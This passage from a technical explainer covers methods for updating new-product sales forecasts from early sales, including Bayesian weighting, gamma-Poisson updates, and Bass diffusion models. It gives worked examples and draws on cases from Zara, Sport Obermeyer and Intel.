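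To estimate seasonal factors, Hu and colleagues convert past sales to shares of each product's total, then fit a model in which the shares depend on the time of year, the product's age, and other effects such as the calendar year. The model can separate season from age only if products launched at different times of year. Dell launched 44 of its 170 products in February, but only two each in April and May. The researchers adjust for season before removing most outliers, because the outlier rule might otherwise delete a genuine peak, such as toy sales after Thanksgiving.

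Suppose the seasonal factor is 1.2 in the launch month and 0.9 in the next. If the product sells 180 units a week in the launch month, its seasonally adjusted sales are 180 / 1.2, or 150, and the forecast for the next month is 150 × 0.9, or 135 a week. Adjusting for season did not improve the forecasts for Dell. A second company in the study supplied its own factors, based on years of sales across many products. Such data are a better source for seasonal factors than a few launches.

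When a promotion falls in a holiday period, the forecaster can easily remove the holiday effect twice. Wang and colleagues estimated their promotion factor of 1.43 after allowing for a 27% rise in sales during holidays. Comparing a promoted holiday week with an ordinary week would give a factor of about 1.8, which already includes the holiday effect. Dividing sales by both that factor and a seasonal factor would make demand look too low.

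The comparable products' figures need the same corrections as the new product's. If their average of 100 includes promoted launch weeks but the new product's figures have the promotion removed, a typical product will appear to be selling badly.

### Who the early buyers are

Even accurate early sales figures can mislead if the first buyers have unusual tastes. *Harbingers of Failure* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2015) studied a US convenience-store chain using sales records from 111 stores and the loyalty-card purchases of 127,925 customers. Of the 8,809 new products these customers bought, 40% survived for three years.

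The researchers took products launched before July 2004 and calculated what share of each customer's new-product purchases had gone to products that later failed. They sorted the customers into four groups by this share and looked at each group's purchases of products launched over the following year. Products with higher total sales in the first 15 weeks were more likely to survive. But products with higher sales to "harbingers of failure", the paper's term for customers whose share was at least half, were less likely to survive.

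With total sales held at their average, raising the harbingers' share of sales from 25% to 50% lowered the predicted probability of success by about 31%. Repeat purchases are normally a good sign, but the drop grew to 56% when the researchers classified customers using only products they had bought at least three times.

The improvement in actual predictions was smaller. On 1,213 later products, always predicting failure was right 54.1% of the time. Using total sales raised this to 55.0%, and separating sales by customer group raised it to 61.4%. Even that gain may be overstated, because the researchers fitted the model to three-year outcomes that nobody would have known when the later products launched. The study also covers only one retailer and mainly predicts survival, so it provides no factor for correcting a unit sales forecast.

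The pattern appeared with only five weeks of sales. Harbingers also bought more of the existing products that few other people buy, and identifying them by those purchases worked about as well as identifying them by their purchases of failed products. A retailer can do that without waiting years to see which launches fail.

Simester, Tucker and Yang (2019), in *The Surprising Breadth of Harbingers of Failure*, found zip codes whose purchases signal that a new product will fail. Households in the zip codes identified at one retailer also bought unpopular products at another. A firm without loyalty cards could therefore use zip codes to see who its early buyers are, as the American Marketing Association suggests in its summary of the research. Evidence from households that moved suggests that harbingers tend to live near each other more because they choose the same places than because they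 influence their neighbours.

Unusual tastes may be only part of the explanation. In an MIT thesis, Yifei Wang (2021) found that harbingers viewed fewer pages and spent less time searching when they shopped online. Customers also bought a larger proportion of failed products when stores were busier, which Wang attributes to their paying less attention. If that is right, early sales from a crowded store may be weaker evidence of lasting demand than the same sales from a quiet one.

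Some early buyers are a sign of later success. *The wisdom of the few* (Mariani, Gimenez and colleagues, 2020) used credit-card records to find "discoverers", people who repeatedly shopped early at new stores that became popular. It then tracked their purchases at stores that opened later, so discoverers were identified without using the outcomes being predicted. Restaurants and other eating places with a discoverer among their first ten customers later attracted about 40% more first-time customers than the average for their age and category. The difference was 33% for food stores and 17% for clothing stores. People with many social contacts were a less reliable sign, and for clothing stores their early purchases had almost no predictive value. The study predicts the success of stores, so a retailer would need to test the method on past product launches before using it to adjust a sales forecast.

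## Updating the expected sales level

After correcting the early figures, the forecaster has two estimates of the product's true weekly level: the average of comparable products and the average of the product's own sales so far. The simplest update is a weighted average of the two, and a short formula gives w, the weight on the product's own sales.

### Deriving the data weight

Write m for the prior mean and ȳ for the product's average sales over n weeks. The forecast is then

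forecast = (1 − w) × m + w × ȳ

Both m and ȳ miss the true level. The prior mean misses it by an amount with variance τ², because true levels differ that much between products. The n-week average misses it by an amount with variance σ²/n, because averaging reduces the weekly noise. The two errors are unrelated, so the forecast's expected squared error is

(1 − w)²τ² + w²σ²/n

As w rises from zero, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Their sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, which requires (1 − w)τ² = wσ²/n. Solving for w gives

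w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Nothing in this derivation depends on the bell-shaped distribution. Insurers use the same weight, which Open Actuarial Textbooks calls Bühlmann credibility. If the true levels and the weekly noise do follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule leads to the same place. The logarithm of prior times likelihood is, apart from a constant,

−(θ − m)²/2τ² − n(θ − ȳ)²/2σ²

where θ is a candidate level. This peaks at the weighted average above, and the posterior is itself a normal distribution centred there. Its variance comes from adding precisions, where a precision is one divided by a variance:

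1/posterior variance = 1/τ² + n/σ²

R-universe's *Normal–Normal Conjugacy for One Mean*, a software tutorial, explains the addition by saying that each independent source of knowledge contributes its own precision.

In the running example, σ²/τ² is 3,600/1,600, or 2.25. *The Normal Model*, a set of course notes, writes this ratio as κ and the data weight as n/(κ + n). With this weight, the prior counts as much as 2.25 weeks of sales at 100 units a week. Averaging it with the two real weeks gives (2.25 × 100 + 180 + 140)/4.25, or about 128 units a week.

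| Weeks of sales | Data weight | Forecast if sales have averaged 160 | Standard deviation of the level | Standard deviation of next week's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 72 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 118 | 33 | 69 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 128 | 29 | 67 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 138 | 24 | 65 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 147 | 19 | 63 |

The forecaster can also update one week at a time, using each week's posterior as the prior for the next. The first week's 180 units raise the estimate from 100 to 125. The second week's 140 units raise it to 128, even though sales fell by 40, because 140 is still above the estimate of 125. Selling 140 units first and 180 second would also give 128, because the model assumes a constant expected sales level, so the order of the weeks doesn't matter.

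The forecaster can give some weeks less weight than others. If week one had a promotion, and the 180 is that week's sales with the promotion's estimated effect removed, the forecaster might give the week a noise standard deviation of 90 instead of 60. The week's precision then falls from 1/3,600 to 1/8,100, and the forecast becomes 120 instead of 128.

### Slow sellers

A normal distribution poorly describes the weekly sales of a product that sells four units a week, because it allows negative and fractional sales. The usual replacement is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of purchases in a week when customers buy independently at a steady average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so there is no separate σ² to estimate.

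A gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers, serves as the prior for the sales rate. It has two parameters, a shape α and a rate β, with mean α/β and variance α/β². Lecture slides from the University of South Carolina derive the update, which needs only addition:

new α = α + units sold
new β = β + weeks observed

If the prior has shape 2 and rate 0.5, comparable products average 4 units a week with a standard deviation of 2.8. If the new product then sells 21 units in three weeks, the shape becomes 2 + 21 = 23 and the rate becomes 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. The new mean is 23/3.5, or 6.57 units a week.

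This is also a weighted average. The weight on the data is n/(n + β), here 3/3.5 or 0.86, which moves the forecast most of the way from 4 to the observed 7. *Posterior mean* (2026) describes β as an effective amount of time, so this prior counts as half a week of sales. The earlier formula gives the same weight because the average noise variance is 4 and the between-product variance is 8, and their ratio is 0.5, the same as β. The Society of Actuaries' *Credibility* shows that the insurers' formula and the full Bayesian answer agree exactly in this case.

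Treating β as time also helps with stockouts. If the product was in stock for only 2.5 of the three weeks, the forecaster adds 2.5 to the rate instead of 3, and the mean rises to 7.67. Three weeks without a sale would lower the estimate to 0.57, not to zero.

Sales of slow-selling products often vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. In *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling of Sparse Count Processes in Retail Analytics*, Pitkin, Manolopoulou and Ross (2018) studied 17 tablet computers on sale in five London supermarkets. Over 364 trading days, one tablet sold nine units, all on three days. Independent purchases at that rate would have fallen on eight or nine different days. The best seller sold 409 units and had sales on 54% of days, compared with the 67% expected at a steady Poisson rate. Price changes and seasons explain some of this variation, but the researchers also found bursts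 of sales that neither explained.

When sales come in bursts, 21 units may reflect only a few independent events, and a data weight of 0.86 is too high. If the variance of weekly sales is three times the mean, the ratio σ²/τ² is 12/8, the data weight falls to 0.67, and the forecast is 6.0 instead of 6.57. Pitkin and colleagues model whether a product sells at all on a given day separately from how many units it sells, let each sale raise the chance of more sales in the following days, and pool information across products. Their model predicted sales better than the existing methods they compared it with, but adjusting the variance may be enough for a retailer with a handful of slow sellers.

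### Logarithms and percentage effects

When noise is roughly the same percentage of sales for every product, the forecaster should apply the normal update to the logarithms of sales. Promotions and seasons also tend to multiply sales by a factor, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

Szabo and Huberman (2008), in *Predicting the popularity of online content*, followed 7,146 new YouTube videos for 30 days and compared each video's early views with its total on day 30. After about five days, the correlation was 0.7 for the raw counts and 0.92 for their logarithms. On the logarithmic scale, the size of the errors no longer depended on how popular a video was. The errors were still slightly skewed toward runaway successes, perhaps because the site promotes videos that are already popular.

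Converting back from logarithms takes some care. Suppose the median week among comparable products is 100 units, and the logarithms of sales have a standard deviation of 0.4 between products and 0.6 from week to week. The ratio of variances is again 2.25 and the data weight after two weeks is again 0.47. Sales of 180 and 140 have a geometric mean of 159, so the new median is

100 × 1.59^0.47 = 124

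The forecast of 124 is the median of next week's sales. The mean is higher because good weeks exceed the median by more than bad weeks fall short of it. If s² is the variance of the forecast on the logarithmic scale, the mean is the median times exp(s²/2). Here s² is 0.44, so the mean is 155. A planner who added up ten weekly forecasts of 124 would badly underestimate the total. The 80% range for next week's sales is also lopsided, running from 53 to 292.

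Zero has no logarithm, so logarithms cannot be used for weeks with no sales. Adding one to every sales figure avoids the error but distorts small counts, so the gamma-Poisson update is better for slow sellers.

### Regressing season totals on early sales

A forecaster with complete records for enough past products can skip the variances altogether. For each past product, the forecaster takes the sales in the first two weeks and the average weekly sales afterwards, then fits a straight line that predicts the second from the first. If the constant-level model is right, the slope of the line is the data weight. With τ at 40 and σ at 60, a large set of past products would give

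later weekly average = 53 + 0.47 × early weekly average

For an early average of 160, this again gives 128. To forecast the total for a twelve-week season directly, the forecaster regresses the total on the first two weeks' sales:

season total = 529 + 3.35 × sales in the first two weeks

The invented product has sold 320 units so far, which gives a forecast total of 1,602. Multiplying 320 by six would instead give 1,920. This proportional scaling, which Wright and Stern used for first-year buyers, is equivalent to a data weight of 1.

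The regression has an advantage when sales typically change after launch. If most products' sales fall by half after the first two weeks, the fitted line includes that decline without an extra assumption. The forecaster needs a separate line for each product age at which a forecast is due, because the slope for four weeks of data differs from the slope for two.

This method's weakness is that it needs many past products. In the example, a slope estimated from nine products has a standard error of about 0.23, so a true data weight of 0.47 could easily be estimated as 0.25 or 0.7. With forty products, the standard error is about 0.10. A high correlation between early sales and season totals can also overstate how well early sales predict later sales, because the totals include the early sales. In the example, that correlation is 0.75, but the correlation between sales in the first two weeks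 and sales in the remaining ten is only 0.62.

Szabo and Huberman forecast each item's later count by multiplying its early count by a constant, which is equivalent to a regression on logarithms with the slope fixed at 1. For YouTube, the multiplier from day 7 to day 30 was 2.13. Average errors fell to about 10% after ten days for YouTube videos and after two hours for stories on Digg, a site where users voted on news links and interest faded within a day or so. A forecast's reliability therefore depends on how much of the product's life has passed, not just on the number of days.

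The Digg result, however, makes early forecasts look more accurate than they would be in practice. The researchers left out the roughly 11% of stories that received most of their votes within the first hour, and they identified these partly by their final totals, which a forecaster would not yet have. Fixing the slope at 1 suits websites better than shops. Popularity on YouTube and Digg varied about a thousandfold between items, so even a noisy early count separated hits from failures. Where comparable products sell similar amounts, the slope should be below 1.

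### Early orders at Sport Obermeyer

Fisher and Raman relied on a similar relationship between early and total demand in their work at the skiwear maker Sport Obermeyer. The early figures were retailers' orders, which arrived months before the season opened in September, while the factory could still make more. Sport Obermeyer had few directly comparable sales histories for each new design, so the prior came from a committee whose members each estimated how many units a product would sell.

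In the model, the firm first chooses how much of each product to make before any orders arrive. It then sees the early orders and decides how many more to make, within the factory's remaining capacity. A surplus unit costs the firm its variable cost minus its clearance price, and a missing unit costs the wholesale price minus the variable cost. The firm tries to minimize the expected total of these costs. Since it cannot undo the first production run, each product has a threshold of early orders below which the firm makes no more.

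To connect the orders to the season, Fisher and Raman assumed that a product's early demand D₀ and total demand D follow a joint normal distribution. They needed five numbers for each product: two means, two standard deviations and the correlation ρ between D₀ and D. They took the spread of total demand from the committee, having found that products with a larger predicted spread did have larger forecast errors. They estimated ρ from the previous season's early and total demand, using one value for each of five product categories. If early orders normally make up a fraction k of the total, the mean of D₀ is k times the mean of D. Its standard deviation is

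σ₀ = σ × [ρ − δ√((1 − ρ²)/(1 − δ²))]

where σ is the standard deviation of total demand and δ is the correlation between early orders and the demand that comes after them. Once the orders are in, the revised forecast is

mean of D + ρ(σ/σ₀) × (D₀ − mean of D₀)

and its standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ²).

Suppose the committee expects a parka to sell 1,000 units with a standard deviation of 300, that 20% of demand normally arrives early, and that ρ is 0.8 and δ is 0.6. The standard deviation of early orders is then 105. Retailers then order 260 units early instead of the expected 200. Each extra order raises the forecast by about 2.3 units, so the new forecast is 1,137, with a standard deviation of 180. Scaling the forecast in proportion to early orders would have given 1,300. If a missing unit costs four times as much as a surplus one, the firm should bring total production up to about 1,289.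 It has already made 400, so it would make 889 more.

Oddly, the committee's disagreement does not affect how strongly this forecast reacts to early orders. If products in a category share the same ρ and δ, σ₀ rises in proportion to σ, so an extra order adds 2.3 units to the forecast however closely the members agreed. Disagreement still widens the forecast's range, which changes how much the firm should make. In the normal update, by contrast, a wider prior with the same weekly noise gives early sales more weight.

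Profits were 60% higher than under the firm's informal reaction to early orders, but the gain came from better production decisions as well as the forecast, so the share due to the updating formula is unknown. In the lecture slides, Li praises the combination of expert opinion with early demand but objects that the application did not use the approximate method the paper developed.

The same trade-off arises when a firm ships finished goods. *Initial Shipment Decisions for New Products at Zara* (Gallien, Mersereau and colleagues, 2015) presents a system designed for the Spanish fashion chain that combines forecast updating with stock decisions. Large first shipments prevent lost sales in a garment's critical first days, but stock kept at the warehouse can go to whichever shops turn out to need it.

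### When the level changes

Letting the weight on the data climb toward 1 makes sense only if the sales level stays constant. *Demand forecasting at Zara* reports that Zara's products make most of their sales in their first few weeks in a shop. For such a product, a forecast of 128 for every remaining week would be far too high by the end of the season, however well the forecaster chose w.

A modest correction is to scale the starting forecast by a multiplier and update that multiplier from early sales. Suppose comparable products sell 140, 120, 100 and 80 units in their first four weeks, and the new product sells 320 units in its first two weeks. That is 1.23 times the 260 expected. With a weight of 0.47 on the observed ratio, the multiplier rises from 1 to 1.11, and the forecasts for weeks three and four become 111 and 89 units. This corrects the overall sales level but assumes that the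 shape and timing of the starting forecast are right.

Patel (2012), in *Optimization-Based Decision Support System for Retail Sourcing*, tested about 20 ways of updating Zara's pre-season forecasts. Patel chose one that uses a weighted combination of two estimates for each coming week. The first is the latest week's sales, adjusted for season, and the second is the pre-season forecast multiplied by the ratio of actual to forecast sales so far. Patel found the weights by trial on one set of garments and tested them on 32 others.

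The best weight on the latest week depended on how far ahead the forecast was. After two weeks of sales, it was 0.8 for the next week, 0.5 for the week after, 0.3 for the third week and 0.1 from then on, so a single weight would have been wrong for most of the season. An earlier comparison on 18 shirts showed that it helps to keep the pre-season forecast in the calculation. A standard smoothing method that used that forecast only to set its first value did badly until about week ten, too late for most reorders.

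Skenderi and colleagues describe forecasting from early sales as an easier problem than forecasting before launch. At Zara, the updated forecasts had a higher median error than the pre-season ones after one week of sales, but a 12% lower median error after two weeks. The 12% figure may slightly overstate the improvement, because the weights came from garments in the same season as the test garments.

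Updating a forecast from the first week alone can produce a large error. One garment sold 2 units in its first week against a forecast of 10, presumably because it had barely reached the shops. Patel's method applies the ratio in full, so it cut the forecast for the rest of the season to 521 units. The garment sold 10,865 in those weeks. After a second week with sales of 1,159, the method's error for the remaining weeks was 8%, compared with 51% for the pre-season forecast. Moving only part of the way toward the ratio, as in the multiplier example above, would have reduced the error in the week-one update.

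### Runaway successes

The normal update moves the forecast by the same fraction of the surprise, however large the surprise is. If the invented product had averaged 300 units over its first two weeks, the forecast would be 194. The standard deviation of the level would still be 29, the same as after an average of 160, even though sales of 300 suggest that the prior does not describe this product.

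Such products are common. One of the 17 tablets that Pitkin and colleagues studied accounted for 75% of all sales. At Sport Obermeyer, according to Li's slides, a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom may have fitted demand better than the normal distribution. That distribution gives extreme outcomes so much probability that its variance is infinite, so a formula built on a ratio of variances can't be used with it.

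Mixing two priors, as a forecaster might for an unfamiliar product, handles this better. Suppose that 19 launches in 20 are ordinary, with the usual mean of 100 and standard deviation of 40, and one in 20 is a hit, with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 100. If sales average 160 over the first two weeks, the probability that the product is a hit is below 1%, and the forecast stays at about 128. If they average 300, the probability is 87% and the forecast is 299, almost equal to average sales so far. The effective data weight rises from about a half to nearly 1 because the sales are so unlike those of an ordinary product.

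It is difficult to estimate how common hits are and how much they sell, because a firm with forty past launches may have had only two hits. The forecaster can try several plausible values for both and see whether the order quantity changes much.

### A wrong prior for a whole class

Partial updating also fails when forecasts based on comparable products are wrong in the same direction for a whole class of launches. Suppose a retailer launches 20 coats in a season when coats are fashionable, and after two weeks they average 150 units a week against a prior mean of 100. Updating each coat separately gives forecasts that average 124. Some coats will sell more than their forecast and some less, but the total forecast for the class will probably be much too low.

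The average across all 20 coats is far more reliable than any one coat's sales, so the forecaster should update the class mean first. If, judging by past seasons, class means vary by about 20 units from one season to the next, their variance is 400. The 20-coat average has an error variance of (1,600 + 1,800)/20, or 170. Its weight is therefore 400/(400 + 170), or 0.70, and the class mean moves from 100 to 135. The forecaster then updates each coat's forecast from 135, using that coat's own sales. The average coat's forecast becomes 142 instead of 124, and the forecast for a coat that has averaged 160 becomes 147 instead of 128.

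When many products launch at once, a forecaster can estimate the prior's mean and spread from the new products themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. *Efficient Empirical Bayes prediction under check loss using Asymptotic Risk Estimates* (2015) notes that a forecaster cannot compute the ordinary Bayesian update without knowing these two numbers. The paper tests its method on 200 book titles, using two months of sales to choose a stock level for the next month that limits lost sales and holding costs. It simulated those two months from a normal model centred on real sales figures, so the test does not show how well the method works with the bursts and runaway successes of actual book sales.

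Pooling can also mislead, because products launched together share the same weather and holidays. A cold fortnight, for example, can make every coat look successful. If a quarter of the variance in the coats' weekly noise comes from these shared causes, averaging over 20 coats does not reduce that part. The weight on the class average then falls from 0.70 to 0.40, and the class mean should move to 120 instead of 135.

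## Updating the parameters of a life-cycle curve

Multiplying the whole starting forecast by one number works only if that forecast peaks at the right time. Suppose comparable products suggest the curve of the invented product A, which has 3,000 eventual buyers and peaks in week 8, but the new product follows product B's curve, with 12,000 buyers and a peak in week 16. After four weeks it has sold 630 units against a forecast of 629, so the multiplier stays at 1.00. After eight weeks the multiplier is only 1.14, even if the forecaster applies the full ratio of actual to forecast sales. That raises the forecast for all later weeks from 1,412 units to 1,609, but the product will sell another 10,191.

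To forecast such a product, the forecaster has to update the parameters that control the curve's height, timing and shape, which in the Bass model are p, q and m. In principle, the forecaster can estimate them from the new product's sales alone, and *The Bass Model*, a note on marketing models, gives four observations as the minimum. But four observations cannot separate A from B, and fewer can give absurd results. If the invented product that sold 180 and then 140 units were a durable good, a Bass curve through both figures would imply at most 810 buyers in total. The equation has no noise term, so it can produce a fall that large only if at least 22% of the market bought in week one. With weekly noise of 60 units, however, noise alone could explain the drop of 40.

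### A common distribution for the parameters

A hierarchical model treats each product's p, q and m as a draw from a distribution that all the products share. Lenk and Rao (1990), in *New Models from Old*, built the Bass model into such a structure, with two layers of priors. One way to write a model of this kind is

sales of product i in week t = Bass curve with pᵢ, qᵢ and mᵢ, plus noise

(log pᵢ, log qᵢ, log mᵢ) ~ normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ

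(μ, Σ) ~ a second, wide prior

The middle line, the first layer, describes how the parameters differ between products. Its covariance Σ shows whether, for instance, products with large markets tend to start slowly. The last line, the second layer, describes the forecaster's uncertainty about μ and Σ themselves. That uncertainty can be large. In the earlier example, the data from nine comparable products were consistent with a between-product standard deviation anywhere from about 16 to 91. A forecaster who used a single estimate of Σ would report too narrow a range.

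Before launch, Lenk and Rao's forecast is the expected value under the first layer. The forecaster has to average the sales curves, not the parameters. If the new product is equally likely to resemble A or B, expected sales in week one are 120, because both products start at 120. Averaging the parameters first gives p = 0.025 and m = 7,500, and so a week-one forecast of 187.5.

Once sales arrive, the forecaster multiplies the prior by the likelihood, as with a constant level. The result has no short formula because sales depend nonlinearly on the parameters. A computer can instead draw thousands of sets of p, q and m from the prior, calculate the curve for each, and weight each curve by how well it matches the sales so far. The weighted average of the curves is the new forecast, and their weighted spread, with weekly noise added, gives the forecast's range.

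Lenk and Rao estimated the priors from various dissimilar products. They say the method's two main benefits are that it forecasts early and adapts to the new product. They also say that competing methods either used an inferior linear version of the model or gave reasonable forecasts only after the inflection point, where growth in sales starts to slow. Priors estimated from dissimilar products are wide, so the early forecasts would have wide ranges too.

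The method needs enough past launches to estimate μ and Σ. *A Bayesian model for prelaunch sales forecasting of recorded music* (2003) applied a hierarchical model to an industry that released several hundred albums a month. Firms with few launches could borrow published estimates. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from 15 articles and used a Bayesian scheme to combine the results with data from a new situation. Published values of p and q are usually annual rates, so a forecaster working in weeks has to divide them by about 52.

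### Why early sales hardly identify market size

Multiplying out the Bass equation shows where the market size enters:

new adopters = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

A and B nearly match in the first two terms, so only the last term can separate m from p. That term grows with the square of the number of buyers so far, so it is small at first. In week five it lowers A's sales by 33 units and B's by 7. A's larger second term offsets part of that difference, leaving sales of 219 units for A and 233 for B, a gap that weekly noise of 60 units would hide.

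A third invented product, C, has 48,000 eventual buyers, with p = 0.0025 and q = 0.19. It sells 120, 142, 169 and 200 units in its first four weeks, within five units of A's sales each week, but eventually has sixteen times as many buyers as A.

Suppose the forecaster estimates from past launches that A's curve is 60% likely, B's 30% and C's 10%, and the new product's sales follow B's curve exactly. The forecaster doesn't know this and allows for noise of 60 units a week.

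| Weeks of sales | Curve A (3,000 buyers) | Curve B (12,000) | Curve C (48,000) | Mean forecast of lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 10,200 |
| 4 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 10,200 |
| 6 | 56% | 33% | 11% | 11,000 |
| 8 | 12% | 68% | 19% | 17,900 |
| 11 | 0% | 98% | 2% | 12,600 |

The first four weeks of sales do not move the forecast from the prior. By week eight the smallest market is unlikely, but the sales are still only 1.2 times as probable under B as under C, so the mean forecast is about 50% above the true total. A curve with a 19% probability contributes more than half of that mean. The median forecast is lower, at 12,000, so a planner should look at the whole distribution before ordering.

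Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, prove that the difficulty does not come from a poor choice of estimation method. They model each purchase as a random event whose rate follows the Bass equation. If the market has M eventual buyers and k have bought so far, the expected squared relative error of any unbiased estimate of M is at least of the order of

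M²/k³

Even if q and the starting rate pm are already known, the forecaster needs about M^(2/3) buyers before the estimate is useful, where M is the market size. For a market of a million, that is about 10,000 buyers, or 1%. When nearly all purchases come from imitation, reaching that 1% takes about two thirds of the time to the sales peak. This is because the number of buyers grows roughly exponentially, so going from one buyer to 10,000 takes about two thirds as long as going from one to a million.

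The wait is shorter when more people buy without being influenced by others. But the proof accounts only for the randomness in individual purchases, which has a standard deviation of about 14 at 200 sales a week. Weather, promotions and bulk orders add noise that would delay the estimate further.

The proof covers only unbiased estimates based on the new product's own sales, so a prior on market size is a legitimate way around it. Baek and colleagues show how much such knowledge can help using seasonal flu, whose spread follows a closely related equation. Two thirds of the way to the peak, about half of their forecasts missed its height by more than 50%. When they supplied the true effective population size, almost 90% came within 50%. A forecaster would have only an estimate of that size, but the test shows that it is the parameter worth the effort to estimate. For a product, a customer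 survey that made 12,000 buyers ten times as plausible as 3,000 would be about as informative as the first eight weeks of sales.

### Bias and drift in fitted parameters

Forecasters who fit the Bass model without a prior usually choose the p, q and m that minimise the squared differences between the curve and recorded sales. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) reports that these estimates change in predictable directions as data accumulate. Across twelve innovations, each 10% increase in the observed number of adopters came with a rise of about 5% in the estimated market size m, a fall of 10% in q and a rise of 15% in p. If that rate held while the number of adopters doubled, the estimate of m would rise by about 40%, which a manager could easily mistake for growth in the market.

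The researchers then simulated sales from a true Bass curve and found drifts of about the same size, so the drifts can occur even when the model is correct. They blame ill-conditioning, which means that the data contain too little information for the number of parameters, and very different parameter values therefore fit almost equally well. Noise can then determine which values fit best. If product B sold 212 units in week six instead of 272, an ordinary bad week, its sales so far would be about 1.5 times as probable under A's small market as under its own.

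In conditions typical of marketing data, the estimates of m and p could be 20% too low and that of q 30% too high. What this does to a forecast depends on the decision. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give the time of the peak in the continuous version of the model as

(ln q − ln p)/(p + q)

For product B, biases of that size would bring the forecast peak forward by about a week and leave its height almost unchanged at 660 units a week, but they would reduce forecast lifetime sales from 12,000 units to 9,600. This would make little difference to a factory sizing its production line for the peak, but a buyer placing one final order for components would run short.

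Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the direction of the drift depends on how real sales depart from the Bass curve. They used a more general curve that lets people's inclination to buy vary and includes the Bass curve as a special case. When sales had a longer right tail than a Bass curve, the estimated market share fell and q rose as more data arrived. When sales were skewed the other way, the estimates drifted as Van den Bulte and Lilien had described. Adding 20% to every estimate of m would therefore not be a safe correction.

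The general curve's parameters could drift more than those of the Bass model, even on data simulated from the general curve itself. On twelve real adoption series, the general curve forecast one period ahead more accurately than the Bass model, but its accuracy fell faster at two and three periods ahead. Van den Bulte and Lilien also found larger drifts when they added parameters. An extra shape parameter is therefore more likely to harm than help a forecast of a season's sales from a few weeks of one product's data.

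### Pooling products that are still selling

Past products with complete sales histories are the obvious source for a prior, but a firm may have too few of them. Products still on sale can help if they share a curve, because pooling their data reduces the noise that hides the curve's bend. If either curve A or curve B is correct, six weeks of sales from one product would typically be only 1.2 times as probable under the correct curve as under the other. With 25 products on the same curve and independent noise, the ratio would be about 100.

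Goldsmith and Sachs (2025), in *Spare part demand forecasting in every phase*, tested this on 175 car parts with nine years of monthly demand. They divided each part's demand by its total so far, then fitted one Bass curve to all the parts. Each part kept its own volume, but all the parts shared the same curve shape and the same ratio of eventual total demand to demand so far. The errors below are for total demand over the rest of the nine years.

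| Months of data | Standard Bass fit, one part | Bass fit with Poisson noise, one part | Pooled fit, 175 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 65% | 58% | 32% |
| 60 | 53% | 52% | 25% |
| 72 | 39% | 38% | 22% |

Changing the noise model helped a little and pooling helped a lot. But the pooled forecasts at 48 months were 28% too high on average, compared with 14% for the single-part version. The pooled forecasts had an average absolute error of 32%, so nearly all of their error came from forecasting too much. The researchers had also selected parts whose growth, maturity and decline all appeared within the nine years, which a forecaster could not have known at month 48.

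Fitting one curve to all products is risky when their life cycles differ in timing. In a simulation with five different curves, Goldsmith and Sachs compared forecasts made at month 60 from a single series with forecasts that pooled one series from each curve. For a product due to peak at month 90, pooling cut the average error from 98% to 22%, because some of the other series had already started to decline. For a product that had peaked at month 30, pooling raised the error from 30% to 81%, because the pooled curve overrode the product's own history, which already showed most of its life cycle.

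A hierarchical model is designed to prevent this error. The estimates of p and q for the product that peaked early would start from the common distribution, but its observed decline would move them away from the average. How far they move depends on Σ, so a forecaster who underestimates how much products differ will make nearly the same error as with full pooling.

### Prices, surveys and leading indicators

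A price cut can make a product with a small market look like a fast-growing one. The generalised Bass model, which Langrené and colleagues also review, multiplies the adoption rate by a factor that depends on changes in price and other variables. Suppose product A's price falls by 10% in week four, and each 1% cut raised the adoption rate of past products by 2%. The factor is then 1.2, and sales rise from 195 to 234. The generalised model accounts for the extra 39 units through this factor, whereas fitting an ordinary Bass model would raise the estimate of imitation or market size.

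The price effect is another parameter to estimate from a few weeks of data, so it also needs a prior. Ramírez-Hassan and Montoya-Blandón (2020), in *Forecasting from others' experience*, take the priors for the generalised model from earlier, similar markets and revise them with the new product's sales. They tested the method in simulations and on room air conditioners, BlackBerry devices and compressed natural gas. The method forecast better than the alternatives when there was little or no sales history, though three products are a small sample.

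When no similar markets exist, a survey of potential customers can provide the prior. *Forecasting demand for a newly introduced product using reservation price data* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2012) used a survey of consumers' reservation prices, the most they would pay. It assumed that this price is related to when a person buys, estimated a demand model from the answers, and updated the model with sales using Bayes' rule. On 23 quarters of South Korean broadband data, the model beat the Bass model, a logistic curve and a Bayesian model based on similar products, both before and after launch. A survey provides direct evidence about the size of the market, which early sales leave uncertain, but this result comes from one service in one country.

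Manufacturers can also look for products whose sales tend to rise or fall before those of others. *Managing Short Life-Cycle Technology Products for Agere Systems* describes a method that Agere, a chip maker, and Lehigh University developed to find such leading indicators. Among 3,500 semiconductor products, they found some whose demand predicted their product group's demand one to seven months ahead, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.95.

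The lower end of that range is less impressive than it looks, because a search through many products will find some high correlations by chance. With 24 months of data, the highest correlation among 500 unrelated products would typically be about 0.57. A forecaster should choose the indicator using data from one period and test it on data from a later one.

*Improving New-Product Forecasting at Intel Corporation* (Wu, Kempf and colleagues, 2010) combines several diffusion models, then uses leading indicators to revise the forecast in a Bayesian framework. Models fitted to the same few weeks of sales are likely to have similar errors, so an indicator from outside those sales can improve the forecast more than another curve. For example, if two forecasts have unrelated errors with standard deviations of 30% and 40%, the best weighted average has an error of 24%. If their errors have a correlation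 of 0.5, the combined error is 29%, hardly better than the first forecast alone.

Intel tested the system on a third of its microprocessor products. Compared with the company's existing method, forecast errors fell by 33%, forecasting time fell from three days to two hours, and the firm saved $11.8 million over four months. These figures are for the whole system and don't isolate the effect of the leading indicators. The test shows that curve updating can work in routine use at a company with many related, short-lived products.

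### Letting the shape vary

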